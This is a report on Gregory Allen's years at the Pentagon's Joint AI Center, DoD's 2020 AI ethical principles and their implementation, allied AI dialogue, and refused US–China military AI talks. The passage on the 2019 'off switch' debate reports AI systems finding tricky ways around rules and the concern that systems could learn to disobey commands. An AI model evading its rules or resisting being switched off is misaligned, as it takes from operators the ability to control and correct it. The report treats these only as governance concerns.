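# Gregory C. Allen at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2019–2022, and his later views on defense AI

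## The Joint AI Center and Allen's jobs there

Gregory C. Allen is an American analyst of artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. From 2019 to 2022 he worked at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the US Department of Defense (DoD) set up in 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI. He arrived as an adviser, became chief of strategy and communications, and ended as director of strategy and policy, a post that covered only one directorate. Three people led the center as a whole before DoD merged it into a larger office in 2022: Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, then Nand Mulchandani as acting director, then Lieutenant General Michael Groen.

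### From Project Maven to a center for the whole department

The JAIC grew out of Project Maven, which DoD began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Outside the Pentagon, Maven became known mainly through a protest at Google, which held a contract for the work. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking management to drop the contract and promise never to build technology for war (Dataconomy, 2022). Jack Shanahan ran Maven before he took over the JAIC. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), he credited Maven with a first set of data, tools and infrastructure, along with models for contracting and testing that the new center could copy. Allen recalled in Air Force Times' *5 questions on the future of the Pentagon’s top AI office* (2020) that only a handful of DoD projects were trying to use AI in operations in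 2018, and that most of its other AI work was basic research with no clear path into use.

In June 2018 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan directed the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to establish the center. Jack Shanahan became its director around the turn of the year, with orders to deliver AI tools faster, spread their effect across the department and coordinate its other AI work. Congress had similarly called for a joint approach to moving AI into operational use in the defense policy act for fiscal 2019. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the March 2019 hearing, spoke of "hundreds of disparate AI efforts" in need of coordination, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). Competition with China and Russia made the work urgent. Jack Shanahan warned that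 their investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages.

DoD finished its AI Strategy in mid-2018 and published an unclassified summary in February 2019. Allen described its five pillars on a podcast, Practical AI's *How the U.S. military thinks about AI*:

- deliver AI capabilities that affect missions
- build a common technical foundation
- train a workforce
- engage industry, universities and allies
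- lead in military ethics and AI safety

The strategy made the JAIC the focal point for all five pillars. The pillars on allies and ethics later led to the AI Partnership for Defense and the 2020 ethical principles. Allen said, however, that the center at first cared most about delivery.

To deliver, the center had to pick projects that had a fair chance of working. Allen listed four tests for a project: good training data existed and the center had access to it, industry or universities already had mature technology for the problem, success mattered to somebody, and real users were willing to try unfinished versions. An early project to predict maintenance needs on H-60 helicopters met the first test, since enough data existed to train algorithms, and Shanahan expected a measurable return on the money. Another project adapted Maven's tools to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and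 hurricanes. Problems that needed five to twenty years of research went to the military services' laboratories and to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research.

The center had little authority over the rest of DoD. It coordinated every DoD AI project above $15 million a year, but Shanahan told the senators that it would not control the execution of those projects or the money the services spent on them. It could press the services to share tools, follow common testing methods and pass on lessons.

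### How Allen came to the center, and what he did there

Allen began in corporate strategy, first at the consulting firm Avascent and then at the space company Blue Origin. He entered defense work through a study for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The Obama White House had discussed writing a report on AI and national security but put it off. Jason Matheny, who led IARPA, asked Allen to attempt it as an outsider, and Harvard's Belfer Center published the result, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in 2017. It traced how the technology was changing and what that implied for different areas of security. Allen then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and advised DoD without pay. When he left for the Pentagon, his CNAS colleague Paul Scharre singled out his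 2019 report there, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*. Allen said on the podcast that Chinese strategists, as he read them, hoped a country that trails in jet engines and aircraft carriers might skip past the leader if AI changed the basis of competition, much as some African countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones.

The start and end dates of Allen's time at the JAIC are firm, but the dates of his individual posts are less clear. The Org's *Gregory Allen*, a profile on a careers site, lists three posts between February 2019 and April 2022 without dating each one. CNAS announced his appointment as chief of strategy and communications on September 10, 2019 (Stevens, *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*), and he still held that title in December 2020, when Air Force Times published its interview. The Diplomat's *Pentagon Hosts Meeting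 on Ethical Use of Military AI* (2020) identifies Mark Beall as the head of the strategy and policy directorate in September 2020, and Thunderbird's *Mark Beall* describes him as its first director. Beall's remit included "strategy and communications", according to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, so Allen probably worked under him.

Allen therefore became director between the end of 2020 and April 2022, but none of his biographies gives the date. He was still at the center in June 2021, when he hosted a panel on China at a DoD conference (covered in JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium*, 2021).

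Descriptions of Allen's work grew with his title. Two biographies survive from his time as chief, both posted by GovExec. In the one with the fuller list of duties, he "advises on" the development and implementation of the AI Strategy and runs relations with industry and universities, market research, legislative affairs and public affairs. The shorter one, *Gregory C. Allen*, lists the same advisory role plus "communications and messaging". When he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it described a much larger job. According to CSIS (2022), he had overseen the development and implementation of the strategy, driven reforms of policy and personnel, developed mechanisms for AI governance and ethics, and led frequent diplomatic engagements, including with China.

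The promotion explains part of the difference. Beall's biographies show that policy, personnel and international affairs belonged to the strategy and policy directorate, so Allen would have taken them on with the post. DoD had finished its 2018 strategy months before he arrived, so he can have overseen only what came after it. The center's two best-known achievements also came before his promotion. DoD adopted its ethical principles in February 2020 and founded the allied partnership that September, while Allen was chief of strategy and communications. He may well have contributed to either, but his later title is not evidence that he did. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2023 biography, *Gregory C. Allen*, repeats the CSIS wording almost exactly, so it adds no independent support. Allen described his role more modestly for a Senate forum. In *Written Statement of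 Gregory C. Allen*, he listed strategic planning, policy and workforce reforms, industry engagement, foreign affairs and AI ethics "among my diverse duties", without saying that he had led them.

### A guide for people who are not engineers

The clearest surviving piece of Allen's own work at the center is *Understanding AI Technology*, a primer of about twenty pages published on April 24, 2020. He wrote it for managers, officers and executives who had to make decisions about AI before they understood the basics. In the foreword, Shanahan counted himself among them, writing that what he knew when he started on Maven would barely have filled a few lines of his notebook. The primer carries a disclaimer that the views are Allen's alone.

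Allen begins with DoD's definition of AI, the ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence. This is broad enough to include autopilots and missile guidance, which the military had used for decades. To show what was new, he uses DARPA's distinction between handcrafted-knowledge systems and machine learning. In a handcrafted-knowledge system, programmers work with experts to write rules of the form "if given x input, then provide y output". Tax software works this way, as did Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In machine learning, people choose an algorithm and run it on examples instead of writing rules. This produces a model that turns new inputs into outputs. Allen notes that handcrafted systems still did taxes better, but machine learning had overtaken them in chess, translation and image recognition.

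It follows that data decides most outcomes. The best algorithms were freely available and ran on ordinary hardware, so an organization's advantage lay in having enough of the right examples. How an algorithm gets them varies:

- **Supervised learning** needs examples that someone has labeled. Allen's rule of thumb for images is at least 5,000 per category.
- **Unsupervised learning** needs no labels and groups items by similarity, which is less predictable. Asked to sort photographs of cats and dogs, it might sort them by whether the sky is blue.
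- **Semi-supervised learning** combines a small labeled set with a large unlabeled one.
- **Reinforcement learning** gathers its own data by trial and error, which suits games and simulators. AlphaGo played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. (Allen gives this as one game every nineteen seconds; the arithmetic comes to about nineteen games every second.)

According to Allen, the most common cause of failure is training data that does not match real conditions. A classifier that learned to spot vehicles in satellite pictures of deserts will do worse over grassland or tundra. Performance also declines as conditions change, unless someone keeps retraining the model. Attackers can also cause failures deliberately. At the March 2019 hearing, Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, showed senators a stop sign that a trained system read as a speed limit sign once someone put a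 small sticker on it. Allen adds that engineers could not apply formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, to machine learning, and that the field had no agreed safety standards. Even experts struggled to explain how a neural network had reached a given answer.

Allen's advice to managers is mostly about organizations. He says they should start with a measure of performance they want to improve and never pursue AI for its own sake. They should ask how much relevant data they have, who can label it, and what might change after deployment. They then have to rebuild the work around the tool, because adding AI to unchanged processes yields "only a tiny fraction" of the possible gain. The choice between a neural network and a decision tree hardly matters to them unless they need an explanation of the system's output.

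The checklist has become more dated than the organizational advice. It was written for offices that train their own models on their own labeled examples, so it fits poorly with large language models, which learn mostly from unlabeled text and which most offices buy ready-made. Allen returned to the organizational advice in his statement to the Senate forum, where he blamed slow adoption more on DoD's policies and processes than on the state of the technology.

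### New powers, and two critical reviews

The center was already changing when the guide appeared. In May 2020 it awarded Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year task order worth up to $800 million for "joint warfighting", meaning AI for combat operations involving several services. According to the American Security Council Foundation's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations*, Mulchandani, then acting director, said the center was spending more on joint warfighting in fiscal 2020 than on all its other missions combined. He also conceded that the task order's ceiling exceeded the JAIC's budget for the next few years.

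The center's leaders called the larger change "JAIC 2.0". Allen explained in his December 2020 interview that every service now had some AI projects, so the department needed a central office less to build them and more to help others build them. He therefore proposed judging the center by how many policy barriers it had lowered and how many programs did their development on the Joint Common Foundation, its shared and pre-secured software environment. For individual projects he preferred simpler measures, such as how many hours aircraft were fit to fly. Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* (2021) describes the center as being in its third phase by November 2021, under Groen, after earlier phases of building capabilities and speeding adoption.

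The defense policy act for fiscal 2021, which Congress enacted over a presidential veto on January 1, 2021, gave the center a board of advisers and the authority to make its own purchases. It also had the center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the chief information officer. Allen thought the main benefit of the purchasing authority would be speed, because the JAIC had until then relied on other offices' contracting staff, who also served other customers. He thought it would also let the center write contracts that the rest of DoD could reuse. He gave testing and evaluation as the example, since much of that work is the same whatever the AI system does.

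Those powers addressed an earlier complaint from outside reviewers. In December 2018 the JAIC had commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to assess how well placed DoD was to use AI. The resulting report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), drew on a review of DoD's AI investments, historical cases and the research literature. It concluded that DoD had failed to give the JAIC the visibility, authority and resources that its mandate required. Coordination remained hard even after the new law. In March 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DoD's inventory of its AI activities left out classified work and that the department had no complete plan for finishing the inventory. DoD officials replied that later phases would deal with the gaps.

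### Merger into the CDAO, and a new name

By then DoD had decided to merge the center into a larger office. A 2021 memo created the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to oversee data, AI and digital services and report directly to the deputy secretary. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks later said she wanted the office "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Craig Martell came from the ride-hailing company Lyft to lead it. When the CDAO became fully operational in 2022, the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the office of the chief data officer stopped operating as separate bodies, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*.

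The CDAO reported directly to the Pentagon's top leadership for about three years. On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which CDAO (2025) presented as a way to speed adoption. In 2019 Shanahan had distinguished that under secretary's long-term research from the JAIC's job of putting existing technology to use, and the move placed both under one official. Some analysts feared that the AI work would lose prominence, but Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster.

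On November 13, 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The department promised that existing programs would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The name follows a September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations as they were.

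Maven now sits in the same office. It began as software for drone video and is now the Maven Smart System, a command platform that Palantir builds. In May, the office's head told a House committee that the system had more than 50,000 users and had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East command from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). In late November, Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running it.

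## The 2020 AI ethical principles and how they were put into practice

In February 2020, DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to every AI system in the department, from weapons to office software. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, proposed the principles after 15 months of work, and DoD reworded all five before adopting them. Allen was the JAIC's chief of strategy and communications at the time, but the Board credits other people with writing the text it proposed.

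### How the Board wrote them

DoD asked for the principles in July 2018, a month after it ordered the JAIC's creation. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, says the request came from the Secretary of Defense, then Jim Mattis. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the Defense Innovation Board, gave the job to its science and technology subcommittee.

According to the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the Board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019. It also invited the public to speak at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel the public session at Harvard. The experts included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and critics of military AI such as Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Inside DoD,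 a working group of about 25 organizations met monthly, with officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then questioned the draft to see whether it would cause problems in operations.

Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the project, wrote the text with members of the subcommittee. She had published on human control of autonomous weapons, and the Board drew on that work when it explained who is responsible for an AI system.

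Allen joined the JAIC in February 2019, seven months into the project. The center was represented in the working group, so he may have contributed there, but the Defense Innovation Board's account does not mention him. (The Allen in its list of experts is John Allen, a retired general who led the Brookings Institution.) Gregory Allen may also have helped with the adoption of the principles, because the Board recommended that the JAIC advise the secretary on the "proper communications and policy issuances" for them, and communications was his job.

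The Defense Innovation Board voted on the principles at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019, after cutting 25 drafts to five. The Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the debate "swirled around the 'off switch question'". Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the Board, said that AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. Defense Daily reported that he wanted an explicit principle that a human can deactivate any DoD AI system. Milo Medin of Google said that engineers could do this by having separate hardware supervise the software, much as they already do for ordinary computer systems.

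The Board did not go as far as Hillis wanted. It noted that DoD already used some weapons that nobody could switch off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. It also thought worries about systems that learn to disobey commands were reasonable. The Board therefore called for a way to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways, but did not promise that a person could always do it. All members voted in favor.

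### What the principles demand, and what DoD changed

The Board could only recommend. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper approved the final version in a memo that DoD released on February 24, 2020, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good not evil* (2020). A later DoD memorandum dates the adoption to February 21. In plain words, the adopted principles demand the following:

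- **Responsible:** People answer for how they develop, deploy and use an AI system. A commander needs to know enough about it to exercise judgment, and cannot blame the software.
- **Equitable:** Developers look for unintended bias and take deliberate steps to reduce it.
- **Traceable:** The people who work with a system understand it well enough for their role. Developers document its data, design and methods so that others can check them.
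- **Reliable:** Developers define what the system is for. They test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** Engineers build the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and make sure that it can be disengaged or switched off if it misbehaves.

GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the list "just about identical" to the Board's. The five headings are the same, but several wording changes affect what a developer has to do.

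The Defense Innovation Board wanted DoD to "avoid" bias, but the principle DoD adopted is only to "minimize" it. This is weaker but perhaps more realistic, since the Board itself noted that every system carries some bias from the choice of data and measures of success. The adopted principle is broader in one respect, because DoD dropped the Board's condition that the bias "inadvertently cause harm to persons". It therefore also covers bias that wastes money or misdirects supplies.

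DoD kept the shutdown requirement but removed the words "human or automated". Neither version guarantees what Hillis asked for, because an automatic cutoff with no button for the operator would arguably satisfy both. DoD also removed the word "escalatory". The Board had worried that AI systems might react to an adversary's systems so quickly that leaders would have no time to calm a crisis, and it suggested safeguards modeled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. The adopted phrase, "unintended behavior", still covers escalation but no longer directs developers to plan for it.

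DoD made the text firmer in other places. It changed the Board's "should" to "will". The Board wanted "technical experts" to understand the systems, while DoD wrote "relevant personnel", which can include commanders and operators. However, DoD also removed "outcomes" from the list of things people remain responsible for, and replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the list of qualities to be tested. A system can be effective in normal conditions and still fail when an enemy tries to fool it. *A Closer Look*, JAIC's article on the adoption, gives no reasons for the changes.

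### One system, five principles

The example is a hypothetical model that flags vehicles in drone video, the kind of work Maven began with. Most of the safeguards come from the Board's explanations.

The team first collects footage and has people label the vehicles in it. The **equitable** principle matters most at this stage. The Board wanted military systems to be "appropriately biased" toward finding combatants and sparing civilians, and it avoided the word "fair" because DoD does not want its fights to be fair. The team should therefore check which mistakes the model makes and who would suffer from them. If the model classifies 95% of vehicles correctly but mistakes one farm truck in five for a military truck, it could put farmers in danger despite its high overall accuracy. The team would then need to add more footage of farm trucks and test again.

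To make the model **traceable**, the team writes a datasheet recording where and when the drones filmed the footage, who labeled the vehicles, and which uses the data is and isn't suited to. After deployment, the system logs who used it and for what purpose. The Board was concerned about "off-label use", such as another unit using the vehicle detector to follow individual cars through a city. The logs would show this, and investigators could also use them after a mistaken strike.

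A **reliable** model needs a stated purpose, such as finding trucks in daylight video over desert. The team tests the model under those conditions, and again whenever they retrain it. If the unit moves to a forested region, the team has to test the model there before anyone relies on it.

The **responsible** principle applies to the people who act on a flag. The model can flag an object that looks like a military truck, but the law of war places obligations on people, not software, so the commander still has to decide whether the truck is a lawful target and whether an attack would harm too many civilians. To decide well, the commander has to know how often the model is wrong, and the analyst needs enough time to look at the video.

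Finally, a **governable** model would detect when the video no longer resembles its training data, for instance in a sandstorm, and then warn the operator or stop flagging. The operator can also turn it off, which is fairly easy here because people can watch the video themselves. Shutdown is harder if the flags go straight into other software that ranks targets or steers drones, since switching off one part may disrupt the rest. The Board advised engineers to isolate such parts so that one can fail without bringing down the others.

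The principles do not specify how many farm trucks the system can flag by mistake or how long an analyst must look at each flag, so someone at DoD has to turn them into procedures.

### From principles to procedures

The Board gave much of this work to the JAIC. The center was to advise on adopting the principles, sort DoD's uses of AI by risk, check whether programs followed the principles, and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. DoD then made the JAIC the focal point for putting the principles into practice, and it ran working groups with the military services and outside experts. Alka Patel led its ethics team, which trained staff through a pilot program called Responsible AI Champions.

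The next push came from Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks. In a memorandum of May 26, 2021, published by the Department of Defense (2021), she reaffirmed the five principles and set out six "foundational tenets" for what DoD calls Responsible AI:

1. **Governance:** oversight and accountability, both across DoD and within each of its parts.
2. **Warfighter trust:** training and testing that give troops good grounds to rely on a system, including monitoring while it runs.
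3. **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and guidance for managing risk from development through purchase and use.
4. **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements that new systems have to meet.
5. **Ecosystem:** cooperation with universities, industry and allies.
6. **Workforce:** hiring and educating people who can do all this.

Hicks made the JAIC the coordinator and created a working council with members from across DoD. The JAIC was to train them with material from the Champions pilot. She gave the council 90 days to produce a first plan and 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish it.

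The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published its own guidelines in November 2021. These were closer to what a developer needs. They divide a project into planning, development and deployment, and list questions for the team to answer at each stage. During planning, for example, the team has to define the task and a baseline for comparison, find out who owns the data, consider who could be harmed, and decide how to go back to the old system if the new one fails.

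DoD released the council's plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after Hicks's deadline. It breaks each tenet into tasks and names an office responsible for each task. The JAIC coordinated the work, and Allen was its director of strategy and policy for at least part of that time, so he may have been involved. He had left for CSIS by the time the plan came out.

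### Do the principles bind anyone?

Critics have called the principles vague from the start. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" was open to many interpretations, and that the principles contained little detail about the battlefield. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a partial remedy. DoD would keep its own definitions of "responsible" and "traceable" but adapt the other three terms to those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for civilian use. For instance, "governable" would become "safe".

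The US delegation had already defended the word "appropriate" at a 2016 international meeting on autonomous weapons. It argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, because the right level depends on what the weapon does, how close civilians are and how quickly conditions change. This is a good reason not to write one rule for the whole department, but it means somebody has to set the level for each system, and the principles do not specify who.

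Enforcement is a bigger problem. Hicks ordered plans, training and reports, but her memorandum set no penalty for ignoring the principles and gave no office the power to stop a program that did. The JAIC could not stop one itself because it did not control the services' programs.

The Board answered that the principles rest on rules that already bind DoD. DoD cannot waive legal review of a new weapon, even when it needs the weapon urgently. Troops who break the law of war can face military justice. DoD also has a large testing organization and formal rules for what it buys. In January 2023, DoD also wrote the principles into the revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

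This answer is more convincing for weapons than for software that helps decide whom to promote. The law of war does not apply to promotions, and software that relies on old personnel records may repeat the prejudices in them. The Board acknowledged this risk and cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho, which had used a flawed automated formula to allocate disability benefits. The Board also conceded that traditional testing methods were "insufficient" for some machine learning systems, especially those that keep learning after deployment, and that DoD might find it impossible to test every way in which many connected systems could interact.

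There is limited evidence that the guidance changed what programs did. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a team that used Pentagon guidelines to review an AI system for reading x-rays. The review led the team to realize that the system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, and to test it on rare types of images. The equitable and reliable principles should catch this kind of problem. But this is a single medical case, and it does not show how the principles would work under the pressure of combat.

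The evidence on oversight is less encouraging. In March 2022, two years after DoD adopted the principles, RSIS (2022), a research school in Singapore, found DoD still "wrestling" with how to make Responsible AI part of the institution. DoD's inventory of its AI activities was still incomplete, which limited oversight because no office can check systems it does not know about. On this evidence, the principles helped teams that wanted to apply them, but there is little sign that they stopped any program whose leaders did not want to apply them.

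### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the government now calls DoD. It was one of three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a "wartime-speed" program for AI. The strategy's passage on Responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefines the term.

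Under the 2020 principles, responsible AI was mainly about how DoD develops, tests and uses its systems. Hegseth's passage is about what vendors build into them. DoD must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and must use models without company policies that could limit lawful military uses. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity. He also gave DoD's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. (The similar phrase "all lawful purposes", which became familiar in DoD's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, does not appear in the strategy.)

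The "any lawful use" clause removes limits vendors set but does not by itself remove the limits DoD sets for its own staff, so the department could apply both the clause and the five principles. For example, a company could no longer forbid DoD to use its model on drone video, but DoD would still have to test the model and be able to turn it off.

The greater threat to the principles comes from the rest of the strategy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants DoD to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for each intended use. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to remove. Hegseth's own list of blockers omits it but includes "test and evaluation and certification", the processes that were supposed to put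 the principles into practice. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

The strategy does not mention the five principles. They probably remain in force in late 2026, since DoD policy normally stands until someone replaces it. But Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and it is unclear how much the office has rewritten since.

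Congress could put some of these safeguards beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board by writing them into law. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, an institute at the National Defense University, the House and Senate armed services committees both moved toward this in their versions of the fiscal 2026 defense policy act, which directed DoD to develop frameworks for governing AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess its models.

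## Work with allied militaries and attempts to talk with China

Seven months after DoD adopted its ethical principles, the JAIC brought allied militaries together to discuss them in a forum called the AI Partnership for Defense. Mark Beall and Stephanie Culberson ran the forum. DoD also tried to raise the risks of military AI with China. According to Allen, who made this public after leaving the government, China's military twice refused to discuss the subject.

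### The first meeting

The partnership first met on September 15 and 16, 2020, by video. Breaking Defense counted some 100 officials from 13 countries, about 20 of them American. The other twelve countries were:

- **NATO members:** Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway
- **Other treaty allies:** Australia, Japan and South Korea
- **Partners without a defense treaty with the US at the time:** Finland, Israel and Sweden

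The JAIC had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly countries, and these twelve had been the most enthusiastic. Beall, who headed the center's strategy and policy directorate, had worked on international cooperation for 18 months by then. Culberson headed its international AI policy.

On the first day, the delegates discussed ethical principles and military uses of AI. On the second, they discussed how to build the principles into the "AI delivery pipeline" (JAIC, 2020), the steps that take a system from design to use.

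The delegations committed to very little. In its launch statement, DoD called the partnership a forum that seeks "values-based global leadership" in defense AI (quoted in Trabucco, 2020, *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*). This statement of purpose doesn't oblige members to adopt DoD's five principles or share data. Culberson said the members could "commit to" responsible AI together, and the organizers planned to meet again early the next year.

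Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, welcomed the partnership but thought DoD had explained too little about how it would work. She expected European data rules to hinder sharing. She also noted that Germany and the Netherlands were missing, and that the members had no strategy beyond their common values. The Diplomat doubted that governments could discuss sensitive technology in any depth without breaking their own export laws or giving away a military advantage.

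### What the forum has produced

DoD soon dealt with the complaint about missing members. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, which brought the total to 16. The forum met four more times before Allen left the JAIC:

- **January 2021:** The members discussed data readiness, or how to get a military's data into a state that AI can use.
- **May 2021:** They compared ways to recruit, train and keep staff who can work with AI, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021).
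- **October 2021:** Britain became the first country other than the United States to host. The subject was governance, including standards, regulation and the management of risk, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021) reports.
- **March 2022:** Canada hosted a meeting on work with industry and universities. JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022) mentions exercises in which delegates worked through scenarios for dealing with companies.

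The CDAO continued the forum after it absorbed the JAIC. Norway co-hosted a meeting on data quality in June 2023, and the members discussed purchasing in April 2024. They first met in person in October 2024 in Reston, Virginia, where they ran tabletop exercises on Responsible AI in closed sessions (CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024)).

Beall's personal goal for the forum was a framework for sharing data and working together on "very powerful, detailed algorithms", and in 2020 the JAIC spoke of new tools for data sharing and joint development. But none of the CDAO's accounts of the forum's meetings between 2023 and 2025 mentions a shared dataset or a jointly built system. At the June 2023 meeting, members were still comparing how they label and organize their data, which they would have to sort out before they could pool it. CDAO (2024) claims that the forum has created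 a "community of niche experts" and a better common understanding of good practice. These are useful to a small defense ministry writing its first AI policy, but they are hard to measure. Some members may also cooperate more closely in private.

The forum has also met less often over time. The JAIC wanted three meetings a year and held the first five within 18 months, but the next six took more than three years. Membership has not grown since 2021. The eleventh meeting, on June 25, 2025, covered practical uses of AI (CDAO (2025)). It was still the latest meeting on the CDAO's blog in December 2025, and it is unclear whether the forum has met since.

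### A forum without the rivals

The forum's thirteen democracies can agree to test their systems carefully, but the forum leaves out the countries whose conduct worries them most, so the agreement does nothing about badly tested systems in China or Russia.

Beall told Breaking Defense that the partnership was "not about countering anybody". He said the JAIC would welcome it if America's competitors adopted responsible AI, though he did not expect China or Russia to join soon. But Defense One's *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI* (2020) presented the partnership as a way to compete better with both countries. The JAIC itself, in announcing the May 2021 meeting, referred to making the most of alliances in an "era of great power competition".

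Beall's reply is about whether the forum was hostile to China and Russia, so it does not answer the objection that the forum could not influence them. A better defense is that the partnership was meant to help allied forces prepare to fight together, which requires compatible systems and similar rules for using them. Allies can work on both without their rivals present. Reducing the risk of an accident between rivals requires a separate channel, which DoD tried to open.

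### Allen's own diplomacy

Little is on record about Allen's own diplomacy. When CSIS hired him, it credited him with diplomacy covering Europe and the Indo-Pacific as well as China, but it named no meeting, date or result.

If Allen had taken over Beall's directorate by March 2022, Culberson probably reported to him when Canada hosted the partnership. But the JAIC quoted Culberson, and did not mention Allen, in its announcements of the first, third, fourth and fifth meetings. The partnership also reached its present membership within eight months of its founding, so much of the recruiting must have happened under Beall or soon after him.

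The reference to China is harder to interpret, since Allen says China's military would not talk about AI. He may have taken part in talks on other subjects, or CSIS may have counted the unsuccessful requests.

### Allen's case that China's military would not talk

Allen described those requests in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, which CSIS published in May 2022, a month after he joined the think tank. He wrote that while he was director of strategy and policy, DoD twice asked the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, for a dialogue on reducing AI risks. Both times the PLA refused to allow the topic on the agenda. Allen gives no dates and does not say that he made the requests himself. If he held that exact title when both requests were made, they took place between the end of 2020 and April 2022.

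He thought talks mattered because the United States could not remove the danger alone. Even if DoD made all its own AI systems safe, a Chinese early-warning system could still wrongly report that American forces were launching a surprise attack. China might then strike in what it believed was self-defense and start a war. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, had recommended in March 2021 that DoD discuss such risks with the PLA.

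Prominent Chinese figures had also called for talks. Allen cites Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel who wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, and Fu Ying, a senior foreign affairs figure in China's legislature. Allen complained that China earned a good reputation from such calls while its military turned down actual talks. China also had little reason to agree to talks, because the United States already published much about its own safety work and got almost nothing in return.

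Allen wanted DoD and the PLA to talk directly. The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the government, so China's foreign ministry has little authority to speak for it. He also wanted the U.S. government to publicize the PLA's refusals to talk, which were unclassified but had never been acknowledged by the U.S. He conceded that persuading the PLA might be impossible, but thought other countries should at least know which side was refusing.

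Allen's article gives only his own account of these refusals and doesn't date them, which makes them difficult to check. They also came at a bad time for military contacts of any kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) cites reports from May 2021 that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had tried and failed three times to arrange talks with a senior Chinese general. Chinese media blamed Austin for asking to meet someone other than his direct counterpart. The PLA may therefore have been avoiding the Pentagon more than the subject of AI. However, Allen says the PLA kept AI off the agenda, which suggests that the two sides were willing to discuss something else.

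Another part of his case is weaker. China supported a ban at the United Nations on using lethal autonomous weapons, while Chinese companies were building and exporting weapons that they advertised as autonomous. Allen saw this as a gap between words and actions. But China had proposed to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development, so building them is consistent with its position. Selling them to other armies is much harder to reconcile with it.

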